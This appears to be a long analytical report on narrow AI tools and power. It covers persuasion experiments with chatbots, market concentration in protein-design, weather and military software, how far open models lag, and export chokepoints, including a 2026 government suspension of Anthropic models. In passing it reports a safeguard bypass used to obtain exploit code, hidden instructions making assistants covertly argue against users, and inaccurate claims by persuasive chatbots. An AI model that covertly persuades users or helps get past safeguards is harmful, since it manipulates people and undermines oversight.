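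Kokotajlo's main worry was that society would reason less well. People would use persuasion tools on their opponents, and also on themselves to strengthen their existing beliefs. Large movements would have the most money and data, so he predicted fewer and stronger ideologies. A reader replied that the number might stay the same while each became harder to leave, and Kokotajlo conceded that he had perhaps stressed the wrong thing. In either case, people would find it harder to agree on problems such as the risks of AI, and he thought even small changes could contribute to wars and revolutions.

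Kokotajlo did not expect a sudden collapse. He wrote that progress would "probably be gradual and slow" and that defences would improve too. He gave a 5% chance that the problem would matter more than AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The post's subtitle asked whether this was "AI takeover without AGI or agency". He later called the subtitle "a mistake in retrospect", after a reader questioned it and suggested that the post was really about power concentrating among people. That better describes most of his examples, in which people choose the message and the AI helps to spread it.

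### How far a conversation moves people

When Kokotajlo wrote, nobody had tested such tools on a large scale. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 76,977 people in the UK. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, and rated the statement again. The best model moved opinions by almost 12 points compared with a control group. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

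They also measured how much each way of improving a model added:

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.6 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o, with different later training | 3.5 |
| Software that picks the most persuasive reply, open models | 2.3 |
| The same software, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

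A larger model is more persuasive, but developers can gain more from how they later train and instruct it. Personalisation, which many people feared most, added very little. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

The closest thing to a narrow persuasion tool in these experiments is the software that chose the chatbot's replies. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change the user's mind most. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one this model scored highest. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial model. The small model could run on a laptop, but the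 scoring model was built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, so a group that copied this method would still have depended on a large supplier.

Research on real elections produced similar results in late 2025. For *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*, Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues had voters in the United States, Canada and Poland talk with chatbots that supported a candidate. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports shifts of 10 points or more among opposition voters in other experiments. About a third of the effect in the *Nature* experiments remained after more than a month.

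### Contests with experts

A campaign that already employs skilled persuaders gains from AI only if the AI is better or cheaper than they are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 written conversations. The AI moved opinions by about 13 points, compared with 8.3 for elite debaters, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 4.7 for ordinary members of the public. Coaching raised the debaters to 9.7 points, but that gain could have been due to chance.

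The AI's advantage came from how much information it could supply. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer measurable.

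*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt et al., 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in which a conversation with AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The models and methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while most of the extra signatures came from people who already did. A party could therefore gain more from using AI to mobilise its supporters than to convert its opponents, although signing a petition takes much less effort than joining a campaign or a protest.

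Some of the results support Kokotajlo's concern about collective reasoning. In the 2025 experiments, 16% of the chatbots' claims were inaccurate on average, but the share rose to 30% in the most persuasive conditions. Lying does not seem to explain the greater persuasiveness, since instructing a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. But a chatbot pushed to produce many facts gets more of them wrong. In the contest with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that people could hardly tell who had given them false information.

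### Why ordinary use is different

Participants in these experiments were paid to talk about politics, whereas a campaign has to attract people's attention itself. Those in the *Nature* experiments also knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out, so the results provide little evidence about covert influence.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot company could change its own users' political views. They built an assistant with web search, voice and other common features, and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some users' assistants to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Other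 users had a normal assistant for eight weeks and then one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 produced by the single open conversation. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, these estimates correspond to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points. The smaller shift could easily be zero, but if it is real, it could decide a close election.

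The hidden arguments appeared rarely and had little effect. The assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never saw a mention, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics about the economy. Among users who did see one, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, perhaps because a remark in a conversation about something else is less convincing than a long argument. Users whose habits gave the assistant more chances to raise the subject saw more arguments but did not change their minds more.

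Users also rated the assistant as more biased than the normal one and were less willing to recommend it. A company that biased its assistant more heavily would be easier to catch, as xAI found in May 2025 when its chatbot Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball.

Velez and colleagues may understate what a determined company could achieve, because they changed only the assistant's instructions, without training it to persuade, and told it to be restrained. But they also chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to change. So far, the results fit Kokotajlo's expectation of a modest effect, although AI's skill in conversation has improved faster than "gradual and slow" suggests.

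Social media feeds avoid part of the attention problem because they choose what people see without waiting for them to raise a subject. They are also narrower systems than chatbots. Governments have fought over TikTok's recommendation algorithm because it controls such a feed. But when Andrew Guess and colleagues showed thousands of Facebook and Instagram users posts in time order, instead of the order the software chose, for three months around the 2020 US election, they found no significant change in the users' political attitudes (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). Meta had not designed its ranking to favour a party, however, so the experiment does not show how much a feed could change opinions if its owner designed it to do so.

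### Reach and rivals

The average effect of a campaign depends on what share of voters it reaches, how far it moves them and how much of the change lasts. Suppose a party gets 2% of voters to talk with its chatbot a month before an election. If each conversation moves opinion by 10 points on a 100-point scale and 40% of the change remains on polling day, the average across all voters moves by 0.02 × 10 × 0.4, or 0.08 points. Doubling the effect of each conversation would raise that average to 0.16 points, while reaching half the electorate instead would raise it to 2 points.

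Opponents can use the same models. In the *Nature* experiments, chatbots could move voters towards either candidate, so two campaigns that reached the same people would at least partly cancel each other out. Rivals can also accuse a chatbot of political bias. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found that people are harder to persuade when they think a chatbot is biased. In a competitive election, more money, volunteers or access to voters would probably be a bigger advantage than a slightly better model.

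A government that can block its opponents' websites and chatbots faces much less of this competition. Its tool does not have to be especially good if citizens hear no reply. None of these experiments tested that situation, since all the participants could read other sources.

### Whom each capability favours

Surveillance strongly favours whoever already governs. Face recognition is useful for political control only with cameras in public places, a database of citizens' faces and officers who can arrest people. Protesters can use the same software to identify police but cannot arrest them. Even if the software were free, governments would gain far more from it than their opponents. How far governments can use it depends on courts, legislatures and the press. The Chinese evidence comes from a country where these place few limits on the ruling party. Turchin's "AI police" would apply the same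 kind of control to laboratories.

Persuasion is less one-sided than surveillance. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap, skilled advocacy could help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals. They also describe two ways it could concentrate power. Large companies, parties and states could afford the best systems and use them most widely. Or, if everyone had access to the same few models, the suppliers could influence even a contest between equals by deciding which positions their models would argue for. This would work only if users could not switch to another model, and the experiments with small open models suggest that they often could, perhaps with some loss of quality.

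Information about the user added only 0.4 points to persuasion in the 2025 experiments. A government with a large surveillance system would therefore probably gain more by using its detailed records on citizens to find the organisers of a protest than to tailor propaganda to everyone else.

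## What makes the supply of a narrow tool concentrated or open

Chinese police departments that wanted face recognition had many suppliers to choose from, since more than a thousand companies won security contracts. A drug company that wants the newest system from Isomorphic Labs, Google DeepMind's drug-design spin-off, has to make a deal with Isomorphic. Both products are narrow AI, so the difference must come from how companies make and sell them.

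### Why suppliers are sometimes few

Training an AI system is a fixed cost, which the developer pays once no matter how many people use the system. Suppose training costs $10 million and each use then costs $1. A firm with a million uses has an average cost of $11 per use, while a firm with ten million has an average of $2, so a newcomer loses money until it grows. If training costs only $100,000, the averages are $1.10 and $1.01, and the smaller firm can survive. This is a good reason to expect more suppliers of narrow tools than of frontier models.

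Data can also protect a leader. A product that gathers data from its users, such as a driverless car, may improve faster than rivals with fewer users. How much this matters depends on what the extra data adds. If errors fall with the square root of the amount of data, a firm with twice as much data as its rival makes about 29% fewer errors, which customers may barely notice. The lead is harder to close where the remaining mistakes come from rare events that only a very large fleet encounters. Exclusive data is a stronger barrier, because a competitor can't get an army's drone video if the army won't share it.

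Secrecy makes rivals repeat experiments that the leader has already done. Switching costs keep customers with a supplier after a better product appears, because the customers have trained staff and built other systems around the old one. Chip designers, for example, rely mostly on software from three firms. Complementary assets can matter more than the AI itself. Meta's ranking software earns so much because Meta also controls the audience.

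### How others get in

When a developer publishes its method, rivals learn what works and avoid many failed experiments. If it also releases the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, rivals can skip the training too, although they would still need the code and data to rebuild the model from scratch. Governments and charities sometimes pay for data that no single company would collect, then give it to everyone. A developer can also train a new system on the outputs of a leading one, which is often much cheaper than gathering the original data. Suppliers often forbid this in their terms of use, but violations are hard to detect.

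*AI and the Economy* (2026) points out that AI lowers the barriers to new firms but also rewards large ones. Economists usually judge which effect is stronger by looking at market shares.

### What a concentration index can miss

The standard measure is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. It squares each firm's percentage share of sales and adds up the results:

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

If four firms have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares, is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. Under guidelines from 2023, American competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

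Suppose that ten firms each sell a tenth of the software that checks legal contracts, and that eight of them build on general model A and two on model B. Measured by firm, the index is 1,000, so the market looks competitive. Measured by underlying model, it is 80² + 20² = 6,800. If the developers of both models rent their computers from the same cloud company, the index for that layer is 10,000. A law firm that left a supplier using model A and picked one of the other nine at random would have a 78% chance of ending up with model A again.

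*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes how several models on the market may depend on the same cloud provider, chip supplier or distribution platform.

The index can also exaggerate dependence. A company with 95% of sales pushes it above 9,000, even if its customers could easily switch. Finding a chokepoint requires asking, at each layer, how long users would need to replace the supplier and what they would lose by switching.

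### AlphaFold and its successors

DeepMind published the method and code for AlphaFold 2 in 2021, and by early 2022 companies could use the trained model too. DeepMind had trained the model on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive to which scientists have contributed structures since 1971. The archive's American managers estimate that repeating the experiments behind these structures would cost more than $20 billion. Neither DeepMind nor anyone who wanted to compete with it had to pay for those experiments.

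AlphaFold 3, which followed in May 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including drugs, so it is more valuable to drug developers. DeepMind at first offered only a website with a daily limit, and released the code six months later after more than a thousand scientists protested. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* reports that only individuals, non-commercial organisations and journalists may use the code, which still excludes companies. The terms also forbid training a similar model on AlphaFold 3's predictions.

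In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs announced a stronger system, IsoDDE, and kept it to itself. According to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, the company's 27-page report gives impressive results but little detail on how to achieve them. Mohammed AlQuraishi, who leads work on open versions of AlphaFold, called IsoDDE a major advance but said "we know nothing of the details". Isomorphic has deals with Johnson & Johnson, Eli Lilly and Novartis, and makes partners versions of the system that draw on different data.

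Open rivals have followed each step. By the end of 2024, researchers at MIT had released Boltz-1, which came close to AlphaFold 3 and was free for commercial use. Its successor, Boltz-2, also predicts how strongly a drug will attach to a protein. In March 2026 the OpenFold Consortium, a non-profit group of companies and universities, released the weights, code and training data of OpenFold3. The consortium reports that OpenFold3 competes with AlphaFold 3 on most types of molecule, but that predicting how antibodies attach to their targets is still difficult.

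Many profitable drugs are based on antibodies, so this was an important gap. In July the OpenDDE Project released a free model that narrows it (*Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine*, 2026). On a set of newly published antibody structures, OpenDDE's top-ranked prediction was acceptable in 66.4% of cases, compared with 51.0% for ESMFold2 and 21.9% for OpenFold3. The project says OpenDDE matches IsoDDE's accuracy at predicting structures, but its own chart of antibody results shows IsoDDE ahead. Outsiders cannot run IsoDDE, so they have to rely on the scores Isomorphic chose to publish.

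OpenDDE came out about five months after IsoDDE was announced. It was fairly cheap to make by the standards of frontier AI. Most of its training ran on 400 graphics processors, while leading developers of general models have clusters of more than 100,000. Its training data came largely from public archives and included structures predicted by AlphaFold that DeepMind had given away. By releasing them, DeepMind helped a competitor to its sister company's closed product.

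Five months is only a rough estimate of Isomorphic's lead, which covers more than structure prediction. The company reports that IsoDDE is better than Boltz-2 at predicting how strongly drugs bind to their targets, and OpenDDE does not yet make such predictions. Isomorphic may also have improved its system since February.

Nobody outside Isomorphic knows how much of its lead comes from private data. Diego del Alamo of the drug company Takeda pointed out that Isomorphic had tried hard to get companies' unpublished structures. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz-2, doubts that such data mattered much, because his team was still making gains with public data. Others can probably catch up if Corso is right, but if he is wrong they may need a similar collection of their own. AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson and other drug companies have begun to assemble one, and are jointly training a version of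 OpenFold3 while each company's structures stay on its own computers.

In November Isomorphic Labs (2026) raised $5 billion to spend on IsoDDE, its own drug candidates, and the facilities to take them through clinical trials. A patent on a successful drug would stop competitors from selling it for years, even if their software were as good as IsoDDE. In this field, lasting concentration is therefore more likely in medicines than in the tools used to design them.

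### Weather forecasting

Weather forecasting, by contrast, has become more open. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an organisation supported by 35 countries, has long run one of the best conventional forecasting systems, which calculates the weather from the laws of physics. It also publishes ERA5, an hourly reconstruction of the world's weather since 1940 that anyone can download.

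Technology companies used this archive to train narrow systems that learn how weather develops. Nvidia and Huawei built early ones. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast on 39 years of ERA5, which took about four weeks on 32 of Google's specialised chips. Remi Lam and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that GraphCast beat ECMWF's main physics model on 90% of 1,380 measures and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute. Google DeepMind released the model's code and weights.

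The public forecasting agencies adopted the technology quickly. Otherwise, private firms might have displaced them. ECMWF tested the companies' models, built its own, AIFS, and put it into daily use in February 2025. It published the model's weights and much of its software, and later that year it opened its full range of live forecasts to everyone, charging only for delivery. The American weather agency, NOAA, trained GraphCast further on its own data. NOAA says the resulting model, introduced in December 2025, needs 0.3% of the computing power of its conventional equivalent.

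Even the best AI models of this kind still need an estimate of the weather at one moment to work forward from. Agencies produce this estimate by combining millions of readings from satellites, balloons, ships and aircraft. The agencies could in theory charge a great deal for it or choose their customers, but they have public funding, and the members of the World Meteorological Organization have agreed to exchange essential data freely.

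The supply is open, but it depends on governments continuing to pay for weather measurements, which open-weight models cannot replace. In March 2025 the US National Weather Service stopped launching weather balloons at two sites and cut back at several others because it was short of staff.

### Palantir's customers

Military data systems are much harder to open up, because the most useful data is secret and the customer builds its work around the software. In 2024 Palantir won a contract worth up to $480 million over five years for the Maven Smart System, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to almost $1.3 billion. In August 2025 the US Army combined 75 contracts involving Palantir's software into one agreement, which allows but does not require the Army to spend up to $10 billion over ten years. NATO has also bought a version of Maven.

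An army that installs Palantir's software connects it to many databases and records how they fit together, including which entries refer to the same vehicle, which unit the vehicle belongs to and who may see its position. Officers then build their routines around this system. The army still owns its data, but a new supplier would have to rebuild the connections, retrain the staff and get approval for its software to run on secret networks.

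Suppose a competitor offered Poland an equally good system for $50 million a year, $10 million less than Poland pays for Maven. Poland would save $50 million over five years, so it would have no financial reason to switch if switching cost more than that. Palantir could therefore charge more than its rivals without losing the customer.

BuzzFeed News reported in 2017 that New York's police force was replacing Palantir with its own system, and that the two sides were arguing over whether Palantir had to supply the officers' past analysis in a form the new system could read. France's domestic intelligence service has found it harder to leave. It turned to Palantir after the Paris attacks of 2015 and renewed the contract for three more years in December 2025, although French officials had long wanted a domestic replacement.

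Large customers have more power than these cases suggest. The Pentagon can pay a competitor to develop an alternative, and Project Maven continued after one supplier, Google, withdrew following employee protests in 2018. Palantir was itself an outsider in 2016, when it had to sue the Army for the chance to compete for an intelligence system. A customer can also prepare to switch suppliers by keeping its data in standard formats, owning the records of how that data fits together, and giving part of the work to a second company.

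The general model inside Maven is easier to replace than Palantir, as the Pentagon's move away from Claude suggests. Palantir's strong position comes mostly from having its software built into its customers' work, so an open model as good as Claude or Grok would do little to weaken it.

### How far open models trail

In other markets, the best open model limits what a closed supplier can demand, because customers can switch to it. Several groups have estimated how far it lags behind closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score on a broad index of ability. On 3 December the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag had been 64 days when its weights were released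 on 4 November, and the lag of the best open model grows by a day every day until someone releases a better one.

Epoch AI uses a different index and finds that open models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap in hacking skill seems to be longer. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in October the leading open model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3, scored 160. Two OpenAI models from March and April scored 157 and 162, and the best closed models scored 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

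*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. An earlier open model, GLM-5.2, was further behind on long attacks against simulated networks than on tests of separate skills.

| Measure | Open model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, December (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
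| General ability, average since January (Epoch AI) | several | 4 |
| Cybersecurity index, October (Mantell and Stewart) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| Separate hacking skills, July (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| Attacks on simulated networks, July (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 |

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) suggests that the cyber gap has broadly held since then. On three newer simulated networks, Kimi matched a closed model from June, about five months before Kimi's weights were released.

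These figures may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, intentionally or not. The comparisons also cannot include any better models that closed developers have not released.

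These measurements all come from general models and are weak evidence about narrow ones. AISI warns that its results on hacking cannot be extended to other abilities. A public agency that releases its model weights is among the leaders in weather forecasting. In protein design, an open model took five months to nearly match one part of a closed system. A codebreaking program that depends on secret intercepts might have no open equivalent for decades.

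The estimates are more useful for role-limited general models, but even there a lag in months does not show whether the weaker model is good enough for a given task. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, using fixes that had not yet reached users. A stronger closed model makes little difference to an attacker with that aim, but a large difference to a defender trying to find new flaws before anyone else does.

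### Products built on someone else's model

Many products that look narrow, like the contract checkers in the example, are a general model with instructions, data and an interface added. Whether they inherit the concentration of the model market depends on how good a model they need. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards a natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than several could, but expected strong competition among less capable models.

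On this view, a company that sorts customer complaints can choose from many models, including free ones, because last year's model is good enough. A company that sells help with difficult research has to offer the best model available or lose its customers, so it depends on a few developers. That dependence has been weaker than it would be under a natural monopoly. Korinek and Vipra described fierce competition among the leading developers in a later paper, *Concentrating Intelligence*, though they still thought economies of scale might eventually concentrate the market. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, counts four substantial providers of closed models.

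Even with several providers, a product maker's supplier may also be its competitor. Cursor, for example, sells a coding tool that runs on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which both sell coding tools of their own. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models how a developer that competes with its customers could favour its own product by giving rivals worse terms of access, without having to set prices below cost. Its formal model has a single dominant developer, whereas in April three large providers supplied models to businesses. Cursor can move its customers from one provider to another, and it has also trained a model of its own. A small firm that had tuned its product closely to one model would find switching harder.

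Common ownership can have benefits. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) considers a merger between a developer and the company that uses its model. The merged firm pays no licence fee, so it gains more from adapting the model to the job and puts more effort into it. But if it has to use its own model, it cannot switch when a newcomer offers one that is easier to adapt. The merger could therefore give customers a better product at first and a worse one later.

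None of this applies to a system like OpenDDE, because it contains no general model from another company, but its users might still depend on one. According to Bogaart and colleagues, biologists now acknowledge using general language models almost as often as specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold. A laboratory could run a free protein model on its own computers and still need a closed general model to write its analysis software.

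Open general models give product makers an alternative to closed ones. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that businesses will increasingly use open models for repetitive work, and that this will attract investment in efficient models for particular fields. But Interconnects also finds that users concentrate on only a few of the many open models available. The developer of a popular open model cannot take back downloaded copies, but it can keep the next version closed. Product makers who rely on the model would then have to keep using the old version, switch to another model or train their own.

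## What happens when access to a tool is restricted or cut off

A company can keep running an open model it has downloaded, whatever the developer does next. If it rents a closed model or needs regular software updates, the supplier can cut off its access within hours, either by choice or because a government orders it to.

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains how governments came to have this power. Companies build networks to save money, and new users tend to join where most others already are, so a few hubs end up with most of the connections. One is SWIFT, the service banks use to send each other payment instructions. Nobody built it as a weapon, but a bank that wanted to leave would have to persuade the banks it deals with to leave too.

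A state with authority over a hub can read the information that passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards could watch everyone. After the attacks of September 2001, for example, American officials used SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. A state with authority over a hub can also shut others out of it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. In 2012 the European Union made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks.

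A government also needs the laws and agencies to give orders to the hub's owner. In 2019, Farrell and Newman thought that the United States could use internet companies to monitor other countries, but that it had no institutions that could make those companies cut other countries off.

*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence in terms of bargaining advantage. By that definition, a state that cuts off a rival and gets nothing in return has harmed the rival without gaining much power.

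An AI tool is a chokepoint if it has few suppliers, its users have no quick substitute, and someone has the authority to withhold it. Farrell and Newman exclude goods that many firms sell and that need no shared network. A free protein model such as OpenDDE would not be a chokepoint either, because its users keep their own copies.

How much a company loses when it is cut off from a tool depends heavily on how long it takes to find a substitute. Suppose a tool is worth $10 million a month to a company. With no substitute, losing it for a year would cost the company $120 million. If the company could switch after one month to something 80% as good, it would lose $10 million in the first month and $2 million in each of the other eleven, or $32 million in all. The supplier loses its sales in either case.

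### Chip design software

Engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to arrange the billions of transistors on a chip and check the design before a factory makes it. Most of it is conventional software, although suppliers have added AI that searches for better layouts. It is a narrow tool because it has little use beyond designing electronics.

Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens have more than 70% of the Chinese market for chip design software, according to MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025). The US government had leverage over all three because Synopsys and Cadence are American, and Siemens, though German, got its chip design business by buying an American company.

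In late May 2025 the US Commerce Department told the companies in private letters that they needed a licence to sell this software to China. Export Compliance Daily (2025) dates Cadence's letter to 23 May and Synopsys's to 29 May. The department withdrew the requirement on 2 July, 34 days after Synopsys received its letter.

TechNode (2025) suggested that trade talks in June might explain the reversal. China had restricted exports of rare earths that April. Manufacturers need these metals for the magnets in electric motors, missiles and many other machines, and China refines most of the world's supply. Tom's Hardware reports that Washington lifted the software controls in exchange for China easing its restrictions on rare earths. Trivium China (2025) thought the ban looked like a negotiating tactic, because keeping it would have been so disruptive. In return, the United States mostly got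 relief from China's restrictions.

The US curbs on electronic design automation (EDA) tools lasted five weeks, which was too short for Chinese chip firms to replace the software. Tom's Hardware describes the Chinese alternatives as far less versatile. Programs the firms had already installed did not all stop working at once. *Chinese Chipmakers See Relief as US Lifts EDA Tool Curbs* (Ning, 2025) reports that foreign suppliers soon told customers in China that sales could resume.

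The ban hurt the suppliers too. Synopsys later said the ban had disrupted new chip projects in China, and gave this as one reason for a disappointing quarter. Even so, after China announced wider limits on rare earths in October 2025, President Trump threatened to restrict exports of all critical software. The two governments set these measures aside within about a month.

### TikTok's recommendation algorithm

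TikTok's algorithm is also a narrow system, which predicts which video will keep a particular person watching. In August 2020 Trump ordered TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app's American business. Two weeks later, China added technology for personalised recommendations to its list of restricted exports. The American government could close the app in the United States, but ByteDance would now need the Chinese government's permission to give a buyer the algorithm that made it popular.

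American courts blocked Trump's first attempts to ban TikTok. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban the app unless ByteDance gave up control. The law also forbade ByteDance to cooperate with the new owners on running a recommendation algorithm. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, accepting the government's concern that China could use the app to collect data on Americans. In Farrell and Newman's terms, the US government feared the panopticon effect and responded with the chokepoint effect.

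TikTok shut down for American users on the evening of 18 January 2025 and came back the next day, after Trump promised to delay enforcing the law. He then postponed enforcement several times. A sale was close in April, but China reportedly withheld its approval after Trump announced new tariffs.

A deal completed on 22 January 2026 put a new joint venture in charge of data, security and moderation for TikTok's American app. The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each own 15% of the venture, and ByteDance owns 19.9%. The venture retrains the algorithm on American users' data and keeps it in Oracle's cloud. ByteDance kept the American advertising and shopping businesses.

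China's export rule therefore had an effect for more than five years. ByteDance had to give up control of how the algorithm runs in the United States, but it kept the original technology and a share of the business. Outsiders can't easily tell how different the retrained version is.

TikTok's algorithm gave China much less power over viewers than over potential buyers, because viewers could find another feed that was good enough. In the week of the US shutdown, hundreds of thousands of Americans joined RedNote, another Chinese app. When India banned TikTok in June 2020, the app had around 200 million users there, and Instagram and YouTube soon attracted many of them with their own short videos. A buyer who wanted TikTok to keep working as before had fewer choices, although one group of American investors offered to buy it without the algorithm.

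### The limited release of Mythos

Anthropic restricted access to its models before any government did. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that the company had limited Mythos Preview to selected partners since April 2026, and that by early June about 200 firms, including Apple, Cisco and Nvidia, had access through a programme called Project Glasswing. InfoQ (2026) reports that Mythos had found 23,019 issues in software, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity.

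On 9 June Anthropic released a newer general model in two versions. Anyone could use Fable 5, but its safeguards passed questions about hacking and some areas of biology to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to Glasswing partners. Customers who wanted help with ordinary programming could therefore use nearly all of the new model's capabilities, but security teams needed Anthropic's permission to use it for questions about hacking.

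### The order of 12 June

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* says the order covered foreigners living in the United States and even the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off both models for everyone but kept its older ones available. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department.

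The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says it then gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open model Kimi K2.7, and all succeeded. If so, the report revealed a weakness in the safeguards but no dangerous skill unique to Fable 5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but others can check its claim about the open model.

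The legal method resembled the one the department had used against chip design software. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the order most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence. Officials had often sent such letters about semiconductors, but those usually covered sales to particular customers, while this one covered every foreigner in the world. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) says the order also stretched laws on transferring technology to cover merely using a model. Washington was using something close to the power that Farrell and Newman had thought it lacked over the internet.

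Customers had to use something else. A writer at ServeTheHome had been making good progress on a software project with Fable 5 until the order stopped the work. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 had been much less accurate on the project. Customers who needed an equal model had few alternatives. Wingrove and Metz report that OpenAI limited the release of its new GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners after a request from the administration. The government therefore had influence over both the product it had cut off and one of the closest substitutes.

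The administration suggested from the start that the block would be short. InfoQ quotes White House adviser David Sacks, who hoped that Anthropic would fix the problem and Fable would return to general release. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some trusted users. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that they included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order.

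Access to Mythos 5 returned more slowly. At the end of June, Anthropic had restored it only for a set of American organisations and was still working with the government to add foreign partners. So even after the formal controls had ended, officials helped decide who could use the strongest version.

Fable 5 also came back with tighter limits. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming. The cut-off of less than three weeks gave the government a lasting role in Anthropic's releases. The company promised to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models, computing power for their tests, and prompt warnings about new ways round the safeguards.

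### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic wanted to limit what the Pentagon did with its model Claude, and the Pentagon refused to accept the limits. Claude is another general model, but the dispute concerned two particular uses.

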